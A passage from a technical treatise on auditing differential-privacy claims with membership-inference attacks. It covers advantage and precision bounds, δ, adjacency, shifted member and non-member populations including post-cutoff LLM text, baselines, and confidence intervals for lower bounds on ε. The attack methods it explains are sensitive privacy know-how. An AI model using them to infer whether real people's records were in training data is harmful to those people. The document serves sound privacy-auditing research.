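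The original bound, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 when ε is above ln 2, or about 0.693. Membership advantage is at most 1, so no attack can violate the bound above that point. For a model with a claimed ε of 1, the bound is about 1.718, while an attack that correctly identified every member and non-member would have an advantage of 1.

The sharpest bound cannot be improved for a fixed pair of datasets. In the randomised-response survey, where ε = ln 3, an attack that assumes the reported answer is true has a TPR of 3/4 and an FPR of 1/4. Its advantage is 0.5, which equals the bound of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1). *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) proves that the bound is tight for every ε when δ = 0, but leaves open whether it is tight for positive δ. A small change to the survey shows that it is. If the true answer appears with probability 0.76 instead of 0.75, the survey satisfies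 (ln 3, 0.04)-differential privacy, since 0.76 = 3 × 0.24 + 0.04. The same attack then has an advantage of 0.52, which again equals the bound.

Each bound can also be turned round to give a lower bound on ε. For a measured advantage of 0.6 and δ = 0, the original bound gives ε ≥ ln 1.6 = 0.47. The formula of Erlingsson and colleagues, ln((1 − δ)/(1 − advantage)), gives 0.92. The sharpest bound gives

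ε ≥ ln((1 + advantage − 2δ)/(1 − advantage)) = ln 4 = 1.39.

If the attack's true advantage on neighbouring datasets is 0.6, a claim of ε = 1 is false, but only the sharpest bound shows this.

### Leaving out δ

The proof of the e^ε − 1 bound assumes δ = 0. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that the bound is therefore not valid for the (ε, δ) guarantees common in private deep learning. The proof is easy to adapt to these guarantees, and *Privacy in Practice* (2022) does so to get a bound of e^ε − 1 + δ.

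Omitting a typical δ of 10⁻⁵ changes the sharpest bound on the advantage only in the sixth decimal place at ε = 1. But some audits use a much larger δ. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) trains two generators of synthetic data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The sharpest bound is then 0.467 instead of 0.462, so an audit that used the pure formula would raise a false alarm if the true advantage were 0.465.

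Omitting δ causes a much larger error when the auditor uses the ratio of TPR to FPR. At ε = 1, δ = 0.01 and an FPR of 0.001, the guarantee allows a TPR of up to e × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.0127. An auditor who omits δ computes ln(0.0127/0.001) and reports ε ≥ 2.54, even though the mechanism satisfies the guarantee. The audit in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) avoids this error by subtracting δ from the numerators of both TPR/FPR and TNR/FNR.

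### Accuracy, precision and unequal groups

Accuracy and advantage are on different scales. Suppose an attack on a model with a claimed ε of 1 has an accuracy of 70% on equal numbers of members and non-members. Its advantage is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, which is within the limit of 0.462. Someone who compares 0.70 directly with 0.462 will wrongly conclude that there is a violation. At ε = 0.1, the same mistake would make every mechanism appear to violate its claim, since even coin flipping has an accuracy of 50% and the bound on advantage is 0.05.

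The conversion between accuracy and advantage also depends on the fair coin. If a fraction p of the candidates are members, the accuracy is p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − FPR), and an attack can score well by always giving the more common answer. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a record with a 10% chance of being a member. An attack that always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time without using the output. Its TPR and FPR are both zero, so its advantage is zero. An auditor who applied the balanced formula would get 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and report a violation of ε = 2.

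Real tests often have groups this unequal in size. In one test by Humphries and colleagues, the members were 123 heart patients from Switzerland and the non-members were 797 patients from elsewhere. Always answering "non-member" would have been right 87% of the time. Humphries and colleagues computed the TPR and FPR separately and subtracted the FPR from the TPR, which removes the effect of the group sizes.

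Precision, the share of "member" answers that are correct, needs its own limit. By Bayes' rule,

precision/(1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) · TPR/FPR.

When δ = 0, the ratio TPR/FPR is at most e^ε, so the mechanism can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. This gives the bound that Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bounding Membership Inference*:

precision ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

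At ε = 1, the limit on precision is 73.1% if half the candidates are members and 96.1% if nine in ten are. A precision of 95% would therefore refute the claim that ε = 1 only in the first case.

Low precision can also hide a violation. Jayaraman and colleagues consider 100 non-members for every member, with ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an FPR of 1%. The advantage can then be as high as 0.98 while the precision is only about one half. They conclude that advantage grossly overestimates the threat here. This is a fair point about the risk to the people in the data, since about half of those the attacker names were never in it. But it doesn't justify correcting an audit for the share of members, because the guarantee limits the TPR and FPR whatever that share is. An attack this strong has a TPR-to-FPR ratio of about 99, which would refute a claim of ε = 4 despite the low precision.

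When δ is positive, no upper bound below 100% holds for the precision of every attack. Thudi and colleagues show this with a one-weight model trained for one step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4, and the target record lowers the weight by 1 if it is in the data. The attack classifies the record as a member when the final weight is below a cut-off. As the cut-off falls, the precision approaches 100%, because the ratio between the tails of the two Gaussians, with and without the record, keeps growing.

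Comparing precision with a pure-DP limit is therefore risky, though the example is less practical than Thudi and colleagues suggest. A precision of 90% would require a cut-off so low that the attack would correctly identify a member less than once in 10¹⁷ runs. Accordingly, their general bound for positive δ depends on how often the attack answers "member" for members, and becomes useless when that is very rare.

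### One model's score

The theorem bounds an attack's advantage averaged over many training runs. A quicker method is to train one model, test the attack on some members and non-members, and report the difference between its true and false positive rates as the advantage. That difference can exceed the bound even when there is no violation.

An extreme example is a program that publishes its whole training set with probability 0.01 and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. When the program publishes the set, an attack can recognise every member and score an advantage of 1, but its average advantage over all runs is 0.01, exactly what the bound allows. An auditor who sees such a run has a good reason not to use the program, but the run doesn't show that the privacy claim is false.

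In a small test, chance alone can push the measured advantage above the bound. With ten members, ten non-members and a claimed ε of 0.5, the sharpest bound is 0.245, but an attack that flips a coin for each record will have a measured advantage of 0.3 or more about 13% of the time. The attack's answers for different records can also depend on each other when they all come from one model, which makes error bars that assume independence too narrow.

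This may explain why Humphries and colleagues measured an advantage slightly above their own bound when they shuffled the records of 920 heart patients and split them into members and non-members. They suggest this happened because they sampled without replacement, which the theory does not assume. But the proof still holds under that kind of sampling, because swapping the names of a random member and a random non-member still changes no probability.

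The attack's threshold is a more likely cause. The attack labelled a record "member" if the model's loss on it was below the best possible threshold. If that threshold was chosen on the same records the attack then scored, it would have fitted chance differences between members and non-members. With 123 members and 797 non-members, the best threshold gives an average advantage of about 0.06 even if the model leaks nothing, which is above the bound of 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

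Averaging can also make a violation hard to see. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who knows only that the training data is a random half of a larger pool. It analyses the exponential mechanism, which picks an item from a list and favours items with a low loss on the data. For some pools, a mechanism with ε = 7.5 limits this attacker to an accuracy of 52.5%. The guarantee would allow an attacker who knew all the other records an accuracy above 99.9%.

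If a developer had claimed ε = 1 for that mechanism, an audit on ordinary records would have found an advantage of at most 0.05 and no sign of a violation. Lowy and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can limit their attacker to two-thirds accuracy without satisfying pure differential privacy for any finite ε.

### When the pair differs by a replacement

The proof swaps one record for another, so the bound needs the ε for substitution, not the add/remove ε that most software reports.

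Suppose each patient rates a hospital +1 or −1, and the hospital publishes the sum of the ratings plus Laplace noise of scale 1. Adding or removing a patient moves the sum by 1, so the add/remove ε is 1, with δ = 0. An auditor compares two datasets that differ only in one patient's rating, which is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The attack outputs "+1" if the published number exceeds the sum of the other ratings by more than 0.4. The probability of that output is 0.726 on the first dataset and 0.123 on the second, so the attack's advantage is 0.60.

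This advantage is well above 0.462, the tightest bound for ε = 1, though the hospital has made no mistake. The add/remove guarantee implies ε = 2 for substitution, which gives a bound of 0.762.

In fact, the limit for such a pair is a little lower than 0.762. Let q be the probability that the attack answers "+1" when the data contains neither rating. Each of the two datasets is an add/remove neighbour of this one, so with δ = 0,

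1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − q) and FPR ≥ e^(−ε) · q.

Adding these gives 1 − advantage ≥ e^(−ε), so the advantage is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.632 at ε = 1. The hospital's ratings reach this limit when the cut-off is 0 instead of 0.4. An advantage of 0.7 on this pair would therefore be a real violation, even though it is below 0.762.

This is the same formula as the bound of Erlingsson and colleagues with δ = 0, so an auditor who uses that bound will not raise a false alarm by confusing the two adjacencies. The original bound also avoids this false alarm because it is looser: e^ε − 1 is never smaller than 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 1 the original bound is about 1.718, which no advantage can exceed, so no mistake could cause a false alarm. The auditor needs to get the adjacency right only when using the sharpest bound.

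An auditor of an add/remove claim can avoid the problem by tossing a separate coin to decide whether to include each candidate record, instead of splitting the data into groups of fixed size. Thudi and colleagues use this kind of sampling. Every dataset that contains the target then has a counterpart that differs only in lacking the target, so the add/remove ε applies directly.

### Why advantage misses violations

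When δ = 0, the proof of the original bound shows that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR, which is a better test than the bound itself. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.001, this limit is 0.0017. An attack with a TPR of 0.05 at this FPR has an advantage of 0.049, nearly 30 times the limit. Comparing the advantage only with 0.462, the limit across all false positive rates, would miss this excess.

The hypothetical attacks below show how much an auditor can weaken the lower bound on ε by using only the difference between two error rates. The last two columns give the lower bounds for δ = 0.

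| TPR | FPR | Advantage | ε from advantage | ε from TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.10 | 3.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The attack with the smallest advantage gives the strongest evidence against the claim. The two methods agree only in the last row, where the attack makes both kinds of error equally often.

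Advantage can never give the larger bound if the auditor also uses the mirror ratio. In terms of the error rates, the sharpest bound from the advantage is

ln((1 + advantage)/(1 − advantage)) = ln((TPR + (1 − FPR))/(FPR + (1 − TPR))).

The fraction on the right is the sum of the numerators of TPR/FPR and (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) divided by the sum of their denominators. It therefore lies between the two ratios, so the larger ratio gives at least as good a bound. The same is true with δ, because subtracting δ from each numerator subtracts 2δ from their sum.

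A lower bound on ε computed from advantage can be much weaker than one computed from the ratio of TPR to FPR. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with ε = 10, and an attack on it had a TPR of 7.8% at an FPR of 5%. The attack's advantage is 0.028, which their formula converts to a lower bound of 0.028. Taking ln(TPR/FPR) instead gives 0.44. Both bounds are far below the claimed 10, but the second is about 16 times the first.

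With Gaussian noise, an audit based on the advantage can miss even large errors. The earlier example of a single training step on the full dataset had ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For these parameters, the sharpest bound on the advantage is 0.975, but the best attack on the correct program has an advantage of only 0.383. If a bug made the noise four times too small, the best attack would have an advantage of 0.954, which is still below the bound, so no attack could expose the bug through its advantage.

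The ratio of TPR to FPR detects it easily. With a cut-off three standard deviations above the non-members' centre, the attack has a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.00135, which gives a lower bound on ε of 6.4.

The gap between 0.383 and 0.975 arises because a single pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise only crudely. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* that developers who first choose ε and then convert it into attack risk overestimate that risk, and so use as much as twice the noise they need. They also warn against choosing the noise by advantage alone, since this can make attacks stronger at low false positive rates.

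Two mechanisms can have the same best advantage, here 0.05, but very different privacy guarantees. A survey that reports the true answer with probability 0.525 has an ε of 0.1. A mechanism that prints the target's record with probability 0.05, and otherwise prints nothing, has no finite ε unless δ is at least 0.05. An attack on this second mechanism can identify a member with no false positives.

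The same weakness affects the choice of an attack's threshold. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* picks the threshold with the largest TPR − FPR on validation data. That is reasonable there because the audit measures the leak as the distance between two Gaussians, and for a true pair of Gaussians every threshold implies the same distance. An auditor who wants a lower bound on ε should look for a large ratio instead, usually at a low FPR or a low miss rate.

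Advantage is the right measure when the claim itself limits it. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, give such a guarantee for a form of DP-SGD in which every record enters one randomly chosen step in each pass through the data. With M steps per pass, E passes and noise of σ times the clipping threshold, the attack's accuracy is at most

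½ + ¼ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1),

if membership and non-membership are equally likely. For 100 steps, 10 passes and σ = 1, the limit is 60.8%, or an advantage of 0.216. An auditor can compare a balanced accuracy with this figure directly, without going through ε. The guarantee is for add/remove in its zero-out form.

Someone judging a published claim may have only an attack's accuracy. If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, the sharpest bound turns that accuracy into a valid lower bound on ε, provided the accuracy is the attack's true average and the adjacency matches. If the paper also gives the TPR and FPR, it is better to start from those. The first attack in the table above would have an accuracy of only 52.45%, but its TPR and FPR would refute a claim of ε = 3.

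## When members and non-members come from different populations

The proof of the advantage bound swaps a training record for a fresh one and requires both to come from the same population. If members and non-members come from different populations, an attack can succeed by recognising the population, without detecting the effect of any single record. An auditor who compares the attack's score with the usual bounds may then report a large violation by a mechanism that works correctly.

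### A correct count that appears to leak everything

Suppose a hospital holds 100 records, each with the value 0 or 1. A single coin toss decides whether they are all 0 or all 1, and everyone outside the dataset has the other value. The hospital publishes the number of ones plus Laplace noise of scale 10. Changing one record moves the count by at most one, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

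The attacker sees one person's value and the published number. If the number is above 50, the attacker assumes that all members have ones, and otherwise that they all have zeros. The attacker then answers "member" if the person's value matches. This fails only when the noise moves the count across 50, which happens with probability ½e^(−5), or 0.0034. The attack has a TPR of 0.9966, an FPR of 0.0034 and an advantage of 0.993. At this ε, Yeom and colleagues' bound on the advantage is 0.105, and the sharpest bound is 0.050. An auditor who used the ratio of TPR to FPR would report ε ≥ 5.69, which is 57 times the claimed ε.

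The guarantee still holds. The attack distinguishes two datasets that differ in all 100 records, and group privacy allows a privacy loss of up to 10 between them. If only one record changes, the best possible attack has an advantage of 0.049.

Deleting a patient's record would hardly affect the attack. The other 99 patients have the same value, so the attack would still call the deleted patient a "member" more than 99.6% of the time.

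### Where the proof needs independence

Humphries and colleagues define a membership experiment in which members and non-members come from different populations. The experimenter picks one of several distributions at random, such as the patients of one hospital among several, and draws the whole training set from it. A member is a random training record, and a non-member is a new record from one of the other distributions. The attacker knows what each hospital's patients look like but not which hospital supplied the training data, so without the model the attacker can only guess whether a record is a member.

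To see why the usual bound fails here, let z be the record the attacker sees, a the trained model and R the other training records. If z is a member, the probability of seeing this model and this record is

Pr(z) · Σ_R Pr(R | z) · Pr[M(R + z) = a].

If z is a non-member, some other record z′ took its place in training, and the probability is

Pr(z) · Σ_z′ Pr(z′) · Σ_R Pr(R | z′) · Pr[M(R + z′) = a].

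When records are independent, R has the same distribution whichever record joins it. Replacing z′ with z then changes each term by a factor of at most e^ε, so the two probabilities differ by at most that factor. When records are dependent, replacing z′ with z also changes the distribution of R. In the hospital's count, a member's record and 99 others all have the same value, either 0 or 1. Switching from one value to the other takes 100 replacements, so the guarantee allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

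In a 2023 conference talk, Humphries and colleagues concluded that a guarantee for this experiment would need noise proportional to the size of the dataset. For the hospital, that means noise of scale 1,000 on a count between 0 and 100. Noise that large would hide which population the patients came from but make the count useless.

### Clusters, hospitals and census files

Humphries and colleagues tested how much this matters for models trained with differential privacy. They used standard attacks that had no information about the dependence. One classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low, and another trains imitation models to learn how a model behaves on its own training data. For comparison, they pooled each set of members and non-members and split them at random.

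Their most extreme test on real data used Adult, a set of US census records for predicting income, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. Within each class, an algorithm separated the records into two clusters of similar people. One cluster supplied the members and the other the non-members, with 10,000 of each for Adult and 2,000 of each for COMPAS. On both datasets the advantage came close to 1 and exceeded the bound for independent records. However, the near-perfect advantage on COMPAS was at ε = 10, where the sharpest bound is 0.9999, so that result alone would not have suggested a violation. The evidence against applying the bound comes from smaller values of ε.

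A milder test varied the proportion of men in an Adult training set while keeping the non-members half men and half women. Humphries and colleagues deleted the gender column so the attack could not use it directly. A model trained only on women with ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about as much advantage as a model trained on a balanced set with no privacy protection. When at least three quarters of the training set were men, the advantage could be negative, meaning the attack did worse than guessing. Income was easier to predict for women, even for a model trained only on men, so the loss attack labeled women outside the training set as members. The attack was detecting this difference between men and women rather than membership.

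The other tests used divisions that already existed in the data:

- For heart disease, they trained on the patients of one of four hospitals and used the other three for non-members. The attack did significantly better than on shuffled records.
- For hospital stays in Texas, they took 10,000 members from one health region and 10,000 non-members from the others. The increase was smaller.
- For census records, they took members and non-members from two files that different researchers had extracted from US census data, and kept only the ten attributes the files shared. The attacks did considerably better than on shuffled records, and DP-SGD made little difference.

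The census test is the most worrying for auditors because both files describe the US population and differ mainly in how researchers selected the records. An auditor who takes non-members from a second public dataset could easily make the same mistake.

Humphries and colleagues stress that "this does not mean that DP is broken or flawed". The training algorithms kept their guarantee, which limits the effect of one record but not what related records reveal. They were less careful in their talk, where they concluded that ordinary attacks "can break the bounds of DP". The bounds that the attacks exceeded assume independent records, and the records in the experiment were not independent.

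They also make a strong case that the danger to people is real. Organisations often train on their own patients or customers, who are not a random sample of the population. If an attacker can tell from a model that its training data came from one clinic, and the clinic used all its patients' records, the attacker can correctly infer that a particular patient was in the data. The clinic may not notice the problem. In the gender test, the models were about as accurate on new records with the same bias as on their training records, so an owner who tested only on such records would see little sign of it. A smaller ε is a poor remedy, because the attack would work even on a patient who had refused to take part. The clinic could instead train on a broader population or keep the model private.

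### The excess on shuffled heart records

In the shuffled heart records, however, members and non-members came from one pool. Sampling without replacement does not explain the slight excess over the bound, although Humphries and colleagues attribute the excess to it.

A direct argument shows that a random split keeps the bound. Take any two records u and v from the pool of 920, and any 302 of the others as the rest of a training set R. One possible split trains on R + u and leaves v out, and another trains on R + v and leaves u out. Both splits are equally likely. The two training sets differ by one replacement, so under substitute adjacency

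Pr["member" for u, trained on R + u] ≤ e^ε · Pr["member" for u, trained on R + v] + δ.

The left side is the chance of a correct "member" answer for u, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false one. Averaging over all choices of u, v and R gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The same argument gives the mirror inequality, and the sharpest bound follows. The records in the pool need not be independent, because the only sampling assumption the argument needs is that the split is random. Lowy and colleagues likewise allow dependent data in their experiment by drawing the training set from a fixed pool.

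Sampling without replacement raises the advantage. If the non-member could be any of the 920 records, it would be a training record 303 times in 920, and the attack would have no advantage then. Excluding those cases multiplies the advantage by 920/617, or about 1.5. The bound still applies to this larger advantage.

Tuning the threshold on the scored records remains a better explanation, because the argument above assumes that the attack's answer depends only on the model and the record. With no leakage at all, the best threshold for m members and n non-members gives an average advantage of about

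0.627 · √(1/m + 1/n).

For 303 members and 617 non-members, this is 0.044. The sharpest bound is below 0.044 when ε is less than about 0.088, so even a model that ignored its training data would appear to violate the bound. With 10,000 of each, the effect shrinks to 0.009, which is consistent with the excess appearing with a small dataset.

Humphries and colleagues may not have set the threshold this way. They built on the public code of Jayaraman (2019), which has a function that picks the threshold with the largest TPR − FPR. Jayaraman applies it to a separate model and separate validation records, which avoids the problem. But the heart experiment used all 920 records as members or non-members, leaving none for validation. Its attack assumed knowledge of the true losses, and the scored records were the obvious source. The conclusion that tuning caused the excess is therefore an inference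 from the code and the sample sizes. The practice is fairly common. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) list calibrating thresholds on the target's data among the reasons that earlier evaluations overstated a leading membership attack.

The definition of adjacency may also have contributed to the excess. Humphries and colleagues treat the ε of DP-SGD as if it were defined for substituting a record, but most software computes it for adding or removing one. If theirs did too, the limit at ε = 0.1 would be about 0.095 instead of 0.050. Repeating the experiment with the threshold fixed in advance could separate the two explanations, because an excess caused by tuning would disappear.

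### Non-members from after the cutoff date

An auditor usually cannot retrain a large language model and has to find non-members elsewhere. If the auditor uses text published after the model's training data ends, which the model cannot have seen, the attack can succeed by telling old text from new.

Suppose 60% of the newer articles mention an event or year after the cutoff, and 1% of the training articles do, perhaps in forecasts. A rule that labels an article "non-member" whenever it contains such a mention has a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.40. The mirror ratio gives ln(0.60/0.01), so the auditor would report ε ≥ 4.1 without querying the model.

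*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) calls such attacks "blind" and shows that they do better than guessing on existing test sets. Dates are only one cause. Even someone who knows the developer's procedure for sampling the training data can struggle to reproduce it, and slight differences are enough for a blind attack.

Matching the two groups on average does not solve the problem either, because unusual records may still reveal which group they came from. For example, 2% of members might have a formatting quirk that only 0.05% of non-members share. A blind attack that looks for the quirk has an advantage of just 0.0195 and would be right 51% of the time on balanced groups. But its TPR is 40 times its FPR, which would give a "lower bound" on ε of 3.7. Auditors look for high ratios at low false positive rates, so they are especially likely to pick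 up such differences.

*FiMMIA* (2025) offers a check for shifted test sets. It extracts simple features from each record, trains a small classifier on them without using the target model, and measures the classifier's AUC on held-out records. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member above a random non-member, so it should be near 50% if the groups match. Most of the recent text and image test sets that *FiMMIA* examined failed badly, though one image set, LAION-MI, was mostly unaffected. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the formatting quirk above would give an AUC of only 51%. An auditor should therefore also check the classifier's ratio of TPR to FPR.

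### What the attacker already knew

A similar error occurs when the attack guesses a person's data instead of their membership. Under ε-differential privacy, such an attack succeeds with probability at most κe^ε, where κ is the success rate of the best single guess made without the output. This bound is called reconstruction robustness. If a sensitive attribute has ten equally likely values, κ is 0.1, and at ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.11.

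Now suppose the attacker knows each person's postcode and can use it to predict the attribute with 60% accuracy. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.6 without using the mechanism's output, so comparing that rate with 0.11 doesn't test the mechanism's privacy. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration*, point out that the proofs of these bounds assume an attacker with no specific knowledge of the target. They report that attacks using such knowledge exceeded the bounds even against DP-SGD.

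The proposed remedy is to measure the attack's advantage. The auditor runs the attack on a target whose record is in the data, then replaces that record with a random one and runs the attack on the same target again. The advantage is the first success rate minus the second. In the postcode example, both rates are 0.6, so the advantage is zero. Because the two datasets differ by one replacement, the tightest advantage bound applies to this difference, whatever the attacker knows about the target.

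Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also object to setting noise levels by an attack's raw success rate, because developers would then add noise to prevent guesses that the attacker could have made without the output. They are right, because the differential privacy guarantee limits only how much the output adds to what the attacker could already infer.

### Subtracting a baseline

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues can subtract exactly because they rerun the mechanism with one record replaced. Auditors who have only a finished model must approximate the second run.

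*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this by repeating the attack, with the same records and membership labels, on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. None of the records are in the blind model's training set, so any success against it must come from differences between the groups. The method counts only the attack's additional accuracy against the target as a sign that the target was trained on the data.

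The result depends on the blind model's training data. In the hospital example, if the blind count comes from a hospital where half the patients have ones, it is around 50 and the attack does no better than guessing. The excess is then the full 0.993, and the auditor attributes all of it to the mechanism. If the blind count comes from 100 other people with the members' value, the attack does as well as before and the excess is zero. A blind model is a fair comparison only if its training data comes from the same population as the members. Even then, a difference in accuracy is not a lower bound on ε.

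*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) generates non-members instead of searching for them. It trains a generator on some of the known members and produces one synthetic record for each remaining member. A coin toss decides which record in each pair the attack receives. The attack also receives information from the target model, such as its loss on the record, while a separately trained baseline classifier receives only the record.

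The method measures the generator's quality by a number c, chosen so that the generator produces any real record at least e^(−c) times as often as the real population does. A baseline with no access to the model then has a precision of at most e^c/(1 + e^c), and Kazmi and colleagues put the attack's limit at e^(c+ε)/(1 + e^(c+ε)). Suppose the baseline has a precision of 60% and the attack 75%. Ignoring sampling error, c is at least 0.41 and c + ε is at least 1.10. The method subtracts the first bound from the second and estimates ε at 0.69.

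But the baseline may have missed some of the generator's faults. If c is really 1.0, the same results show only that ε is at least 0.10, and a correct claim of ε = 0.5 would look false. This could happen because the target model's loss may reveal which records are synthetic better than anything the baseline learned. Kazmi and colleagues therefore say their estimate is not a lower bound. Their formal test can reject the joint claim that the generator is this good and the model is this private, but it cannot show which part is wrong.

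Kazmi and colleagues also define adjacency one way and test it another. Their definition of differential privacy adds or removes a record, but their test compares a model trained on the record shown with a model trained on a different real record, which is a substitution. With a perfect generator and an add/remove ε of 1, an attack can have a precision of up to 88.1%, while their formula allows only 73.1%. An auditor should therefore use the substitution ε in the formula.

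The method can still help compare models. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, measured leakage was higher for overfitted models, larger models and models trained with a larger ε.

### Setting the odds in advance

An auditor who knows the odds of membership can correct exactly for different populations by using each group's membership probability in the precision limit. Suppose the auditor includes each candidate independently, with probability 0.8 for patients over 65 and 0.2 for younger patients. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit for the older patients is then 91.6%, compared with 73.1% at even odds.

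The looser limit in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) is for auditors who have to estimate the odds because they did not set them. A valid correction needs an upper bound on how well a record's features predict membership. A classifier gives only a lower bound, since a better one might find differences that it missed. The inclusion decisions must also be independent of each other. In the hospital's count, the false alarm arises because one coin decides all 100 values. A correction based on one record's features would change nothing there, because each value is equally common among members and non-members over many repetitions.

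The simplest solution is to toss a separate fair coin for each candidate before training and include only those whose coin lands heads. Suppose the hospital does this with 200 patients who all have the value 1. The earlier attack now labels nearly all of them members, whether or not they are in the data, so its advantage is zero. The candidates can come from any population and be as similar as the auditor likes, because the coins make each candidate's membership independent of everything else in the pool.

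However, random inclusion requires control over training and leaves out some real records. Kazmi and colleagues note that leaving records out can make the model less useful, and that random inclusion is impossible once training is over. An auditor who starts after training, with no record of a random selection, can report that an attack beats a strong baseline. To claim a violation of ε, the auditor would also need a proven limit on how much the two populations differ.

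## From error counts to a lower bound with stated confidence

An auditor has only counts from an experiment, and when the counts are small, a correct mechanism can easily appear to leak too much. The auditor therefore computes ε from the highest attack error rates that are plausible given the counts, instead of from the measured error rates.

### The multi-run procedure

Dorseuil and colleagues set out the usual procedure, which has five steps:

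1. Fix the two neighbouring datasets, the attack rule with its cut-off, the number of runs and the error level, such as 5%.
2. Run the mechanism n times on each dataset, with fresh randomness each time.
3. Apply the rule to every output. Count the true positives in the runs with the canary and the false positives in the runs without it.
4. Compute a lower limit on the TPR and an upper limit on the FPR, each with an error probability of at most 2.5%.
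5. Put the two limits into both formulas for ε, keeping δ, and take the larger result.

The 5% is split because the bound is guaranteed only when both limits hold. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. When both hold, the result cannot exceed the true ε. The mirror formula uses the same two limits, so taking the larger of the two results does not lower the confidence.

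Because the runs are independent, each count follows a binomial distribution. (Scores from many canaries in one training run depend on each other and need a different calculation.) Clopper–Pearson limits are calculated directly from that distribution. For x "member" answers in n runs, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur with the same probability. In a spreadsheet, these are BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x) and BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1).

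### Twenty-five true positives against five false ones

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, the attack produces 25 true positives and 5 false positives. The ratio of true to false positives is 5, and ln 5 is about 1.61. This is above the claimed 1, so it looks like a clear violation.

But a correct mechanism could easily produce these counts. If the true FPR is 0.85% and the true TPR is 2.31%, their ratio is within the limit of e. An audit would still produce five or fewer false positives about 15% of the time, and 25 or more true positives over a third of the time. When an attack's true ratio is exactly at the limit, the plain ratio exceeds it in roughly half of audits.

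The Clopper–Pearson limits are 0.01624 for the TPR and 0.01163 for the FPR, so

ε ≥ ln((0.01624 − 0.00001)/0.01163) = 0.33.

The mirror formula gives only 0.005, so the counts do not refute the claim. With 5 false positives, the auditor would have needed 44 true positives to refute it. If the same rates held over 10,000 runs per dataset, giving 250 true positives and 50 false positives, the lower bound would rise to 1.21 and refute the claim.

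### Zero false positives, and the most that n runs can show

If the attack produces no false positives, the plain estimate of ε is infinite, but the upper confidence limit on the FPR is still 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, for n runs on each dataset. With 1,000 runs on each, this limit is 0.0037, and 25 true positives give ε ≥ 1.48. An attack that makes no mistakes in 20 runs on each dataset gives only ε ≥ 1.60.

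The same formula shows how much any audit of a given size can certify. The best possible result is n true positives and no false positives, for which the lower bound is

ln((0.025^(1/n) − δ)/(1 − 0.025^(1/n))).

Annamalai and colleagues report confidence levels in published audits from 95% to 99.999%. The table gives the largest lower bound on ε at three levels, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Runs per dataset | 95% | 99% | 99.999% |
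|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.28 | 2.91 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.60 | 5.24 | 4.40 |
| 10,000 | 7.90 | 7.54 | 6.71 |
| 100,000 | 10.21 | 9.85 | 9.01 |

Ten times as many runs raise the highest lower bound on ε that an audit can establish by only about 2.3. To refute a claim of ε = 8 at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 11,000 runs on each dataset, even if the program outputs its training data every time. An audit with 1,000 runs that reports no violation of ε = 8 is therefore not evidence for the claim, because it had too few runs to detect a violation. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra runs, so someone who intends to accuse a developer publicly has little reason to stop at 95%.

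### Approximate intervals

Other methods give larger lower bounds from the same counts, 25 and 5. The table uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, or 97.5% confidence limits on each rate.

| Method | Lower bound on ε | Error rate guaranteed at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.33 | Yes |
| Normal approximation for each rate | 0.49 | No |
| Katz-log interval for the ratio | 0.65 | No |
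| Bayesian credible interval | 0.72 | No |
| Bootstrap | about 0.8 | No |

The normal approximation is worst when errors are rare, which is where auditors look for large ratios. Suppose a mechanism satisfies ε = 3 and the attack has a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 0.2%. In 13.5% of audits with 1,000 runs, the attack produces no false positives. The approximation then gives an upper limit of zero for the FPR and an infinite lower bound for ε. In such an audit with 40 true positives, the exact method gives a lower bound of 2.05.

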